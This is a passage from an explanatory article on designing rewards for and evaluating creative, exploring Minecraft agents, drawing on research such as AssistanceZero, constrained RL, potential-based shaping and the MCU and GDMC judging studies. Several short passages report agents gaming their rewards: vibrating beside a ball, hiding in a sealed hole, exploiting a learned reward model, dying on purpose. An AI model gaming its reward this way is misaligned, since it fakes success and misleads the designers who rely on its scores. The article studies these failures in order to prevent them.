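If tastes vary more gradually, the reward can depend on a short numerical description of each person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers this description from a person's choices and uses it to recover different users' rewards in simulated control problems. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) infers it from a few comparisons and also gives it to the policy, so that one model can behave differently for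 different users. A Minecraft agent could ask a new player to choose between a few pairs of houses before it starts building.

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from text and small simulations. Taste in houses may be harder to infer, because a player who chooses one of two houses may be responding to its shape, materials, setting or any combination of these.

### Learning which differences people notice

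People can also help a designer by judging which builds look alike. They often agree on this more easily than on which build is best. MAP-Elites keeps the best solution of each kind, but someone has to define the kinds. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learn these distinctions from people's judgments of similarity.

A judge sees three solutions and decides whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. A network places each solution at a point $z$ on a map, and training moves the points until their distances agree with the judges. If a judge says that the second solution is more similar to the first, the penalty is

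$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two points and $m$ is a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is 1, the similar pair is 2 apart and the other pair is 2.5 apart. The penalty is 0.5, and it disappears once the second distance exceeds the first by at least 1. MAP-Elites then uses the map as its grid. As the search finds better solutions, the judges compare those as well, and the network updates the map.

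In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach as many different positions as possible. The researchers scored the quality and variety of everything the search found from 0 to 100. The search scored 72.5 with the learned map and 74.8 when given the positions that defined variety, but only 54.5 when the map came entirely from comparisons of random solutions at the start. As with the Pong agent, early feedback became less useful as the solutions improved. A program answered the comparisons, so the result shows what the method can do with perfectly consistent judges.

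Ding and colleagues also used the method to generate varied images from a text prompt, replacing live judges with a model trained on human similarity judgments. In a blind comparison, people found these images more varied than an ordinary selection of the best-matching images in 66.7% of answers, and less varied in 24.8%. They preferred the method's images overall by 58.4% to 31.9%. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method and reports that its solutions varied more in the ways people cared about than solutions from methods without human feedback.

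In Minecraft, judges could compare sets of three houses and teach the network that a new roof matters more than one extra block does. The method would then keep a good cottage and a good boat-roofed house in separate cells. The designer would still need a measure of quality within each cell. Judges might also disagree about similarity, with some grouping houses by shape and others by material.

### Building alongside a person

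An agent that works with one player at a time can avoid combining many people's tastes. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps a person build a house in a simplified Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. They treated the task as an *assistance game*, in which the person and the assistant share a reward but only the person knows what it depends on.

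The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. There are about $10^{400}$ possible houses. The person and the agent share a score, which rises by 1 point when either of them places a correct block or removes a wrong one, and falls by 1 point when either places a wrong block or removes a correct one.

The assistant has to decide when it knows enough to act. Suppose it is 70% sure that an empty cell needs stone. Placing stone has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the assistant is only 40% sure, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it does better to wait and watch the person place a few more blocks.

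A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly at this. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A network predicts which kind of block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next, and a search based on AlphaZero's uses these predictions to plan.

The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. A model that only imitated the recordings built too slowly, finishing 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people finished 95%. Models trained only to earn reward built faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Combining imitation with planning worked best and produced a simulated builder about as fast as a person.

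The table compares assistants working with this simulated builder on houses they had not seen in training. An action here means placing or breaking a block.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated builder | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates a builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
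| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house and saved the simulated builder 66 actions. The two imitating assistants hardly helped.

The researchers then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times: once for practice, then, in varying order, alone, with the better imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high, the person could break one block and it would remove the other extra blocks.

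The person decides what looks good, so the reward contains no judgment of beauty. If one player wants a cottage and another wants a boat-roofed house, the assistant can help each of them without deciding which is better. This makes the approach attractive for shared building, but an agent that plays alone has nobody to watch and would need another source of reward.

The researchers also assigned each participant a house to copy, shown as a transparent outline in the game, so participants did not invent anything. In the assistance game, the goal is set before the first block is placed and never changes, but people often discover what they want while they build. A player might notice that a half-finished cottage roof looks like a hull and decide to build a boat instead. The assistant would still treat every earlier block as evidence for the cottage and might finish the original roof. A designer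 could train the assistant with simulated builders who change their plans, but it would then also have to learn when the player's earlier blocks no longer indicate the goal.

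## Combining the reward terms with survival and score

An agent that plays alone learns from one number, so the designer has to combine exploration, building, survival and any game score into a single reward. The designer can add the terms, multiply them, turn some into limits or switch between them. These methods differ mainly in how much a gain in one term can make up for a failure in another.

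### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3$$

The weights determine how much of one term offsets another. For the roaming Minecraft agent, for example, one death cancelled the reward for discovering three biomes. Because the terms are added together, an agent that never builds can also make up for it by walking further.

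A small change in a weight can change the agent's whole behaviour. In the world with the berry bush and the diamond, the agent does best to stay at the bush if the diamond is worth less than 12.35 and to walk to the mine if it is worth more. The change is more gradual when the terms reward variety. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) describes an agent rewarded for varied actions and varied states in a small room with a corridor. With more weight on actions, the agent stayed in the middle of the room, where it had the most moves available. As the weight moved towards states, the agent spent steadily more time in the corridor.

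An exploration bonus can easily outweigh the score. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) used a map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots appeared in new places every episode. An agent with a fixed novelty bonus was distracted by the dots and did worse than an agent trained on the goal alone. Across 61 Atari games, an agent given a bonus from random network distillation had only a 49% chance of beating one trained on the score alone. Tuning the bonus's weight for each game did not solve the problem, because the best weight also changed during training.

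The balance between a visit bonus and the score shifts as novelty runs out, even if the designer never changes the weights. Suppose the score averages 0.1 per step, and the bonus starts at 1 and falls with the square root of the visit count. The two are equal by the hundredth visit, and by the ten-thousandth the bonus is a tenth of the score. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. A designer who values exploration for itself can renew the bonus by restarting the counts in each new world.

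Finding good weights by trial and error also gets harder with every term. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) worked with the games company Ubisoft on an agent that had to reach a goal while following rules, such as staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each rule. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and reached the goal reliably. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

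The weights on reward terms matter less when the terms favour the same behaviour. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies a task in which an agent reproduces a dictated sequence. Getting further in the sequence earns more task reward and at least as much of any non-negative bonus, so under mild conditions changing the bonus's weight doesn't change the best policy. In Minecraft, exploring and building compete for time, so a designer can't assume that the weight has no effect.

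### Products and gates

Multiplying reward terms, rather than adding them, suits values that are worth little without each other, such as novelty and quality in a building. If one agent scores 10 for success and 0 for variety, and another scores 5 for each, their sums are both 10, but their products are 0 and 25. The objective that scored several attempts together also multiplied average success by variety.

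Products need some care:

- Both scores must be zero or more, because −5 times −5 is also 25.
- The zero point matters. Adding 1 to every score turns the products 0 and 25 into 11 and 36.
- The designer must decide what to multiply. If an agent scores (10, 0) in half its games and (0, 10) in the other half, the product is 0 in every game, but the product of its averages is 25.
- An agent that starts at (0, 0) gains nothing by improving only one score, so it may never start learning.

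A gate is a product in which one factor is a pass-or-fail test. For example, the agent might receive the quality score for a house only if the house has an entrance, and 0 otherwise. Unlike an ordinary product, a gate gives no credit for exceeding the requirement, so the agent has no reason to add extra doors. CreativeGame used softer gates that kept a quarter or half of the score after a failure, so a beginner that fails the test still has a score it can improve.

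### Survival as a limit

A constraint lets the designer maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost, and $d$ is the limit on $J_C$. One way to make survival a constraint instead of an objective is to set the cost to 1 for a death and 0 otherwise. With $d = 0.10$, the agent may then die in at most 10% of games.

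The usual way to train such an agent is the *multiplier method*, which adjusts the penalty automatically:

1. Train the agent for a while on the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is the current penalty.
2. Measure how often the agent dies.
3. Update the penalty with $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and repeat.

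With $\lambda = 2$, $\eta = 5$ and deaths in 30% of games, the new penalty is 2 + 5 × 0.20 = 3. If deaths then fall to 6%, the penalty drops to 2.8.

This method can handle the limit on average risk that no fixed reward could express. In the earlier example, a penalty of 50 per death gives the bold plan 10 − 50 × 0.20 = 0, the same as the idle plan, and the modest plan 4 − 50 × 0.10 = −1. Because the bold and idle plans tie, the choice between them depends on the limit, which the agent meets exactly by playing boldly in half the games and idling in the rest. The best policy under a constraint may therefore need to choose at random.

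Roy and colleagues let the designer state each rule as the share of time it must hold, such as having energy left 99% of the time. Their agents could learn to reach the goal while obeying any one of five rules. When all five applied at once, the agent obeyed them but never learned to reach the goal, much like a Minecraft agent that stays safe in a sealed hole and does nothing else. They solved this by adding a rule that the agent must reach the goal in 99% of episodes and using that rule's multiplier to increase the weight on the main reward.

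They also found that a penalty can grow without limit. When they required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, the penalty kept rising until training collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the main reward's weight always added up to 1 prevented the collapse.

A game score can also serve as a constraint. Chen and colleagues trained one policy on the score and another on the score plus a novelty bonus, and raised the weight on the score whenever the second policy scored lower than the first. This gave a 65% chance of beating training on the score alone, compared with 49% for a fixed bonus. In their test map, the weight on the goal fell while the agent was searching and rose after it had found the goal. The method treats score as the main aim, so a designer who cares more about exploration should require a minimum score rather than the best possible one.

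### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

As the boat race showed, reward shaping can change which policy is best. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a football robot that earned rewards for touching the ball and learned to vibrate beside it. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell had shown how to avoid this with *potential-based shaping*:

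$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$F$ is the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ is any number the designer assigns to each state, with 0 for the end of the game.

Suppose the potential is 0 in the meadow, 5 in the field and 10 in the mine, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first step east gives a shaping reward of 4.5 and the second gives 4. Digging up the diamond ends the game and gives a shaping reward of −10. The discounted total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. The shaping rewards the agent on the way to the mine, but the walk is still worth 8.1 and the berries 10.

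The same cancellation happens with any potential. Each later state's $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting state remains. The agent's actions can't change that potential, so every policy from the same start gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

Most exploration bonuses depend on the agent's past and don't have this form. Forbes and colleagues convert them with *Generalized Reward Matching* (GRM), which pays each bonus and later takes it back. With a delay of $D$ steps, the reward for most of the game is

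$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D} F_{t-D}$$

If an agent earns 1 for finding a lake, the delay is one step and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent loses 1/0.9, or about 1.11, at the next step, which is exactly 1 after discounting. When the game ends, the agent loses any bonus not yet taken back.

In a puzzle where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, agents with an ordinary visit bonus tended to linger. In one setting they took about 60 steps per episode, compared with 37 for agents using GRM with a ten-step delay. Agents without a bonus failed to learn the task. The guarantee does not cover most forms of empowerment, because empowerment depends on the agent's future actions.

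GRM therefore suits a designer who values exploration only as a means to an end, because it removes any lasting reward for exploring. Two policies that earn the same score are equally good under GRM, even if only one of them sees the whole map. In a sandbox game with no other reward, every policy would be equally good, including standing still.

### The guarantee in practice

A guarantee about the best policy is little help in predicting what an agent will learn in limited training. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (*Minding Motivation*, 2025) tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles. They trained agents with no bonus, a visit-count bonus, a bonus for random actions, or a curiosity bonus based on prediction error, and tested each bonus with and without GRM.

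The score measures how much each trained agent differed from an agent with no bonus in where it spent its time. It is 0 if the two spent the same share of time in every place and 2 if they visited none of the same places. Each cell shows the score without GRM, then with it.

| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
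| Random actions | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the agent with no bonus in only five of the twelve cases. This is consistent with the proof, since not all the agents had reached the best policy. The agent with no bonus failed to learn the key-and-door puzzle in two of ten runs, so some of the differences from it were improvements. In the four-room map, most of the bonuses seem to have distracted agents from the goal. In a larger key-and-door puzzle, only the visit-count agents succeeded, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it.

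Long games cause a more serious problem because the deduction grows with the delay. If the discount factor is 0.99 and GRM takes a bonus back 1,000 steps later, the deduction has to be about 23,000 times the original bonus. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that agents in Montezuma's Revenge never scored a point when all the deductions came at the end of the game. Agents did better with a one-step delay, but still scored significantly less than with the plain bonus. Fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training also made scores fall quickly.

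Their own method changes the bonus only when the bonus would otherwise make the agent prefer an action that is worse for its score, or avoid one that is better. A version that introduced these corrections gradually scored significantly higher than the plain bonus. The score is still the aim, so the method has the same drawback as GRM when the designer values exploration for its own sake.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

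Some terms conflict so directly that adding them makes little sense. SMiRL rewards familiar states, while a novelty bonus rewards unfamiliar ones, and equal weights would largely cancel out. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, made an agent that uses one of the two rewards in each episode. A *bandit*, an algorithm that learns which of several options pays best, makes the choice. Its feedback after each episode is

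$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|$$

where $H$ is the state entropy of the episode and $H_{\text{rand}}$ is that of an agent acting at random. Suppose the random agent's entropy is 2. If seeking surprise raises it to 2.6 and avoiding surprise lowers it to 1.8, the feedback is 0.3 and 0.1, so the bandit learns to prefer seeking surprise.

The agent learned to seek surprise in a maze, where it found the goal, and to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it learned to survive. On a large map with randomly moving butterflies, it learned to avoid surprise by catching them, and caught more than half. The agent received no game reward in any of these environments. In simplified Atari games, it nearly matched an agent trained on the score in Freeway, but controlling entropy had little to do with scoring in Space Invaders and Seaquest.

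The bandit selects for the largest change in entropy, whether or not it improves play. When the map was crowded with butterflies, even random movement caught most of them, so avoiding them changed the entropy more than catching them did, and the agent learned to avoid them. In Minecraft, the same rule could lead the agent to hide in the sealed hole if hiding changed the entropy more than roaming did.

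### A complete reward for the Minecraft agent

Suppose the designer wants an agent that explores, builds original and attractive houses, and rarely dies. One possible objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\frac{E}{40},\,1\right) + \frac{B}{1.5}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{death}) \le 0.10$$

$E$ is the number of different biomes, block types and crafted items the agent finds in a game. Only the first find of each counts. With a $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus, the agent could reach an $E$ of 40 by entering the same biome about 430 times.

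$B$ is the sum of the scores of the agent's three best builds in the game. Each score is quality times novelty, and a build without a roof and an entrance scores 0. Quality is the chance that players would prefer the build to a typical house on the server, as estimated by a reward model trained on players' comparisons. Novelty runs from 0 for an exact copy of an earlier build to 1 for the first build of the game. Earlier builds stay on record after demolition, so the agent can't earn the reward again by rebuilding one.

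The designer chose 40 and 1.5 because a skilled player typically reaches those values, so each half of the sum is worth about 1 for such a player. The figures below are invented to show how the objective ranks different ways of playing.

| Way of playing | $E$ | $B$ | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sits in a sealed hole | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Builds the same cottage 20 times | 20 | 0.7 | 5% | 0.97 |
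| Roams and never builds | 80 | 0 | 9% | 1.00 |
| Explores and builds three different houses | 36 | 1.5 | 8% | 1.90 |
| Does the same, but takes more risks | 40 | 1.8 | 25% | 2.20 |

The risky agent has the highest total but breaks the survival limit. In the multiplier method, any penalty above about 1.8 per death puts the careful builder ahead of the risky agent. If exploration were not capped, the roaming agent would score 2.00 and beat the careful builder without placing a block.

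Adding the two halves is the better way to start training. Multiplying them would give the roaming agent 0, but it would also give a new agent that had never finished a house 0 for everything it explored.

During training, the agent receives any increase in the total as soon as it happens, minus the penalty if it dies. It also needs to see what it has already found and built, just as an agent with a visit bonus needs to see its visit counts.

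### Warning signs and repairs

The designer should log each term separately, since a rising total can hide a term that has stopped working, and should also watch videos of the agent playing. Viteri and colleagues show that a visit-count bonus can reward an agent more for keeping a changing display switched on than for inspecting the world, which would look like successful exploration in the logs.

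Roy and colleagues note that penalties at every step can teach an agent to end the episode early, while bonuses at every step can teach it to delay the ending.

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One term supplies nearly all the reward | The terms are on different scales | Divide each term by what a skilled player earns |
| The exploration reward dries up and the agent becomes idle | Counts carry over between games | Restart the counts in each new world |
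| The agent keeps triggering the same changing scene | The bonus counts images | Count finds that the game records |
| Deaths are rare, but the agent finds and builds nothing | Hiding satisfies the survival limit | Require a minimum number of finds or builds |
| The death penalty keeps rising | The agent can't yet meet the limit | Rescale the multipliers, or start with a looser limit |
| The agent seems to die on purpose | Penalties at every step make short games better | Replace them with a limit on how often the problem occurs |
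| The building score stays at 0 | No early build passes the gate | Give partial credit, or use potential-based shaping for gathering materials |
| The same three houses appear in every game | Novelty counts only within a game | Compare builds with those from recent games too |
| The building score rises while the houses look worse | The agent is exploiting the reward model | Ask players to compare recent builds, and retrain the model |

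## Judging the finished agent

An agent can earn a high training reward by exploiting a mistake in it, so the designer needs a separate test. For the Minecraft agent that explores and builds, it could work like this:

1. Recruit judges who had no part in the training. If some players' comparisons trained the reward model, other players should judge the result.
2. Run the agent in worlds it has never seen. Have skilled people and a randomly acting agent play in the same worlds for the same length of time.
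3. Show the judges whole episodes without telling them who is playing. A clip of one original house doesn't reveal that the agent built it 20 times.
4. Score each quality separately. The game's own records can supply map coverage and achievements, as in the Crafter study of adults and children. Judges can rate originality and looks, and watch for signatures of play such as self-made rules.

Comparing the trained agent with a random agent and skilled people helps show what the scores mean. If the random agent does nearly as well as the trained one, the test rewards something that takes no skill. If skilled people do badly, the test is probably measuring something other than good play.

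### What an automatic judge counts as creative

Judging by hand is slow, so *MCU* (Minecraft Universe) automates it. The framework has 3,452 basic tasks, such as mining stone or decorating a cave. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, first writes criteria for each task. It then receives one frame for every 1.5 seconds of video of the agent and scores six qualities from 0 to 1: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, correction of errors and creative attempts. In a test on 30 samples, automatic scoring cost about an eighth as much as human labelling.

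The researchers report 91.5% agreement with human ratings. This is the average of GPT-4o's F1 scores for the six qualities, measured against the judgments of twenty expert players who compared pairs of recordings of the same task. It covers only the 236 pairs in which the players preferred one recording, because the researchers removed pairs that players called a tie or equally bad. The score for creativity was 100, but a judge of creativity would be most useful for close calls like the ones removed.

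Rating one recording at a time was harder. For creativity, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's was 0.63, and the correlation between two people's was 0.69. For task progress, the figures were 0.78 and 0.83. GPT-4o's ratings therefore matched people's nearly as well as people's matched each other's, but people agreed only moderately about creativity.

The researchers tested four agents from 2022 and 2023: OpenAI's imitation model; a version of it trained further to obtain diamonds; STEVE-1, which follows written instructions; and GROOT, which copies a task from a video. All four did poorly on creativity across 35 tasks. The first three did poorly again on a larger set of 150 tasks, which didn't include GROOT. We can't conclude much about current agents from these results, but the higher success rates in *GROW* don't show whether agents have become more creative.

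MCU also defines creativity narrowly. Its instructions to GPT-4o give examples of what to credit, including unusually shaped rooms and distinctive decoration for a house, but the example for digging three holes is using different tools. An agent that digs three good holes with one shovel may get no credit for creativity, though a sensible person might do the same. The criteria also penalise "wandering aimlessly" and actions unrelated to the task, so an agent that abandons a hole to follow a river loses points. MCU can show how well, and to some extent how inventively, an agent carries out an instruction, but not whether it finds something worth doing by itself.

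MCU also allows researchers to train agents on GPT-4o's scores. They then need a different judge to evaluate those agents, for the same reason that they could not use MineCLIP to determine whether agents trained with it dug good holes.

### Asking people several questions

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, released the human judgments behind the 2022 BASALT rankings. Besides choosing the better of two players, each judge answered more specific questions. For the house task, these covered:

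- whether either player had harmed the village
- which player chose the better location
- whose building seemed most like a house
- who left fewer unnecessary blocks
- who used more suitable blocks
- whose house better matched the village's style
- whose house looked better
- who seemed more human

The separate answers show what an overall ranking leaves out. GoUp, the winning team's agent, came fairly close to the human players in how often it made a waterfall. It did poorly on all the other waterfall questions, including where it put the waterfall and how good its picture was, which a success rate for making waterfalls would not have shown.

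Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check the judges' answers. It should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, since an agent that achieves almost nothing also damages very little. If judges often preferred its houses, the designer should suspect careless judging or a bad question.

The dataset can show which of two attempts people prefer and why, but neither it nor the rankings can show whether an agent is original. An agent that looks human isn't necessarily original either, since most human players build ordinary houses. The judges may not have watched everything. They spent an average of 375 seconds comparing two house-building videos, while people recording demonstrations took an average of 391 seconds to build one house.

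The Generative Design in Minecraft competition, or GDMC, uses human judges for whole settlements. Since 2018, entrants have submitted programs that build a settlement on a map the entrants have not seen. Judges explore the results and give four scores from 0 to 10:

- *Adaptability* is how well the settlement suits its terrain.
- *Functionality* is what it offers players and its imagined inhabitants.
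- *Narrative* is how well it tells a story about who lives there and how it came about.
- *Aesthetics* is mainly whether it avoids design errors that a person would notice at once.

In the GDMC settlement generation challenge in Minecraft, a score of 5 means a judge can't tell whether a person or a program made the settlement. Salge, Aranha and colleagues (2021) explain in *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* that the organisers avoided scoring by formula because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

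The results in GDMC's *2024 Settlement Generation Competition* (2024) show how much depends on the choice of qualities:

| Team | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecificProtagonist | 5.32 | 5.57 | 7.11 | 6.41 | 6.10 |
| Shadow Wizard Money Gang | 5.02 | 5.08 | 4.45 | 5.45 | 5.00 |
| PanderWorld | 2.80 | 5.45 | 5.55 | 5.23 | 4.76 |
| Niels-NTG | 2.55 | 4.68 | 4.43 | 5.70 | 4.34 |
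| Last Minute | 2.77 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 4.05 | 2.64 |

PanderWorld built an underground town for pandas and came third. Without the adaptability score, it would have come second, averaging 5.41 to Shadow Wizard Money Gang's 4.99. A designer who wants settlements with a story might prefer PanderWorld's, but couldn't tell that from the final ranking alone.

Even four scores can miss what judges care about. Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt (2023), in *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, studied judges' comments from 2018 to 2020, partly because a judge had said their favourite settlement was not the one they had scored highest. Judges praised variety, although it was not a criterion. They also wanted the buildings to look like they belonged together, and the researchers could not determine how much variety was ideal. Designers should therefore ask judges for their favourite as well as their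 scores.

GDMC can show how good a finished settlement is, but not how an agent plays, because the programs don't have to gather materials or survive the night. A designer can still use GDMC's questions to judge what an agent builds.

### New worlds and new rules

An agent can fail at a familiar task when its surroundings change. In an easy version of one MCU task, GROOT started on an empty plain with a bed in front of it, and its average progress towards sleeping was 0.85. When the agent and the bed were inside a house, this fell to 0.50. GROOT sometimes opened a chest or walked out of the door instead of going to bed.

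The researchers also trained agents to hunt sheep, using from 100 to 10 million different starting situations. Agents trained on few situations did well in those and much worse in others, and the gap closed only at about 10 million. BASALT's reserved worlds are now public, so a designer who reuses its tasks should create new worlds and keep them private.

Even in a new world, a language-model agent may already know the rules from its training data, as in Pokémon Red. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with 70 newly invented text games. The player sees a short string of characters and chooses actions without knowing the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that standing on a certain symbol triples the length of a bridge. Many of the games have a creative mode where the player can try things out without using up the limited steps in each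 level, and the scoring doesn't penalise exploration.

At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Among the models that played all 70 games between May and August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won the most, with 50. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but when the researchers told it the rules, it won 69 and almost stopped using creative mode. This is good evidence that the main difficulty was discovering the rules rather than carrying out a plan.

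DiG-bench can show whether an agent learns from its own experiments. It doesn't test originality or taste. Every level has a hidden condition for winning, so the agent doesn't choose its own aims. The human result doesn't measure average ability, because the players tended to be people who enjoy puzzles and only one of them had to succeed. Most models played each game once.

The comparison between known and unknown rules would work in Minecraft too. A designer could change some crafting recipes and tell only half the agents. If the uninformed agents eventually made the same items as the informed ones, they must have discovered the new recipes. If they kept trying the old recipes, their earlier success probably depended on what they already knew.

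### Judges who disagree or get bored

Judges can disagree because some are careless or because their tastes differ. To find out which, the designer can show each judge a few of the same builds again a week later. Careless judges will contradict themselves, while judges with different tastes will mostly repeat their answers.

Hervé and colleagues found that some judges treated a feature as a mark of quality, while others saw it as a choice of style. Judges' experience with the game may also matter. Entrants have complained that some judges evidently don't play Minecraft. Such a judge might admire a trading harbour, which does nothing in the game, and overlook the unlit corners where monsters appear.

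Judges can also tire of a style. In 2019, one GDMC judge called an entry "very different" and its skyscrapers outstanding. Salge and colleagues report that high-rises introduced that year became familiar as other entrants adopted successful ideas. Some judges thought sharing good solutions had raised overall quality, but others complained of seeing the same buildings again and again.

A judge's boredom can help show whether an agent repeats itself, but it distorts ratings of a single house, because the rating then depends on how many similar houses the judge has already seen. The designer can use one group of newcomers to rate individual builds in random order, and a second group to predict the next build in a long series from one agent, as in the test for open-endedness. If the second group's predictions are nearly always right, the agent has probably stopped producing new kinds of builds.

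The series has to be long enough to show what the agent can do. Suppose an agent knows ten building styles and picks one at random in each world. In three worlds, it can show at most three styles, and it has a 28% chance of using the same style more than once. One GDMC contributor pointed out that judging on a few maps discourages entrants from writing programs that make such large choices.

### Average ratings and originality

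Averaging people's ratings hides differences in taste, as it does in a reward model, yet evaluations often measure an automatic judge by its agreement with the average. Suppose ten people score a cottage and a boat-roofed house out of 10. All ten give the cottage a 6. Four give the boat-roofed house a 10 and six give it a 3, for an average of 5.8. The cottage wins although nobody loves it, and an automatic judge that predicted the averages perfectly would also choose it.

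Disagreement among judges doesn't prove that a house is original, since they can also disagree about an ugly one. A better evaluation separates novelty from value, as the definition of creativity does, and reports how widely the judges' ratings of value vary and how many judges chose each build as their favourite. GDMC similarly has an innovation award, which the organisers and developers give separately from the main ranking.

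### A checklist for published claims

A reader can put these questions to any claim that an agent's play is "creative" or "open-ended":

1. Did the training reward, or a closely related model, also judge the result?
2. What did an agent have to do to count as creative? Changing tools while digging is a much weaker achievement than designing a new kind of house.
3. How did skilled people, a random agent and a simple script do on the same test?
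4. Were the worlds new to the agent, and could it have known the rules or designs from its training data?
5. How many whole episodes did the judges see, and who selected them?
6. Are exploration, originality, looks and survival reported separately?
7. Did anyone compare the agent's work with its own earlier work?
8. How many judges were there, how much did they disagree, and did the analysis leave out ties?
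9. If the claim is about open-ended play, how long was the longest run, and was the agent still producing new and worthwhile things at the end?
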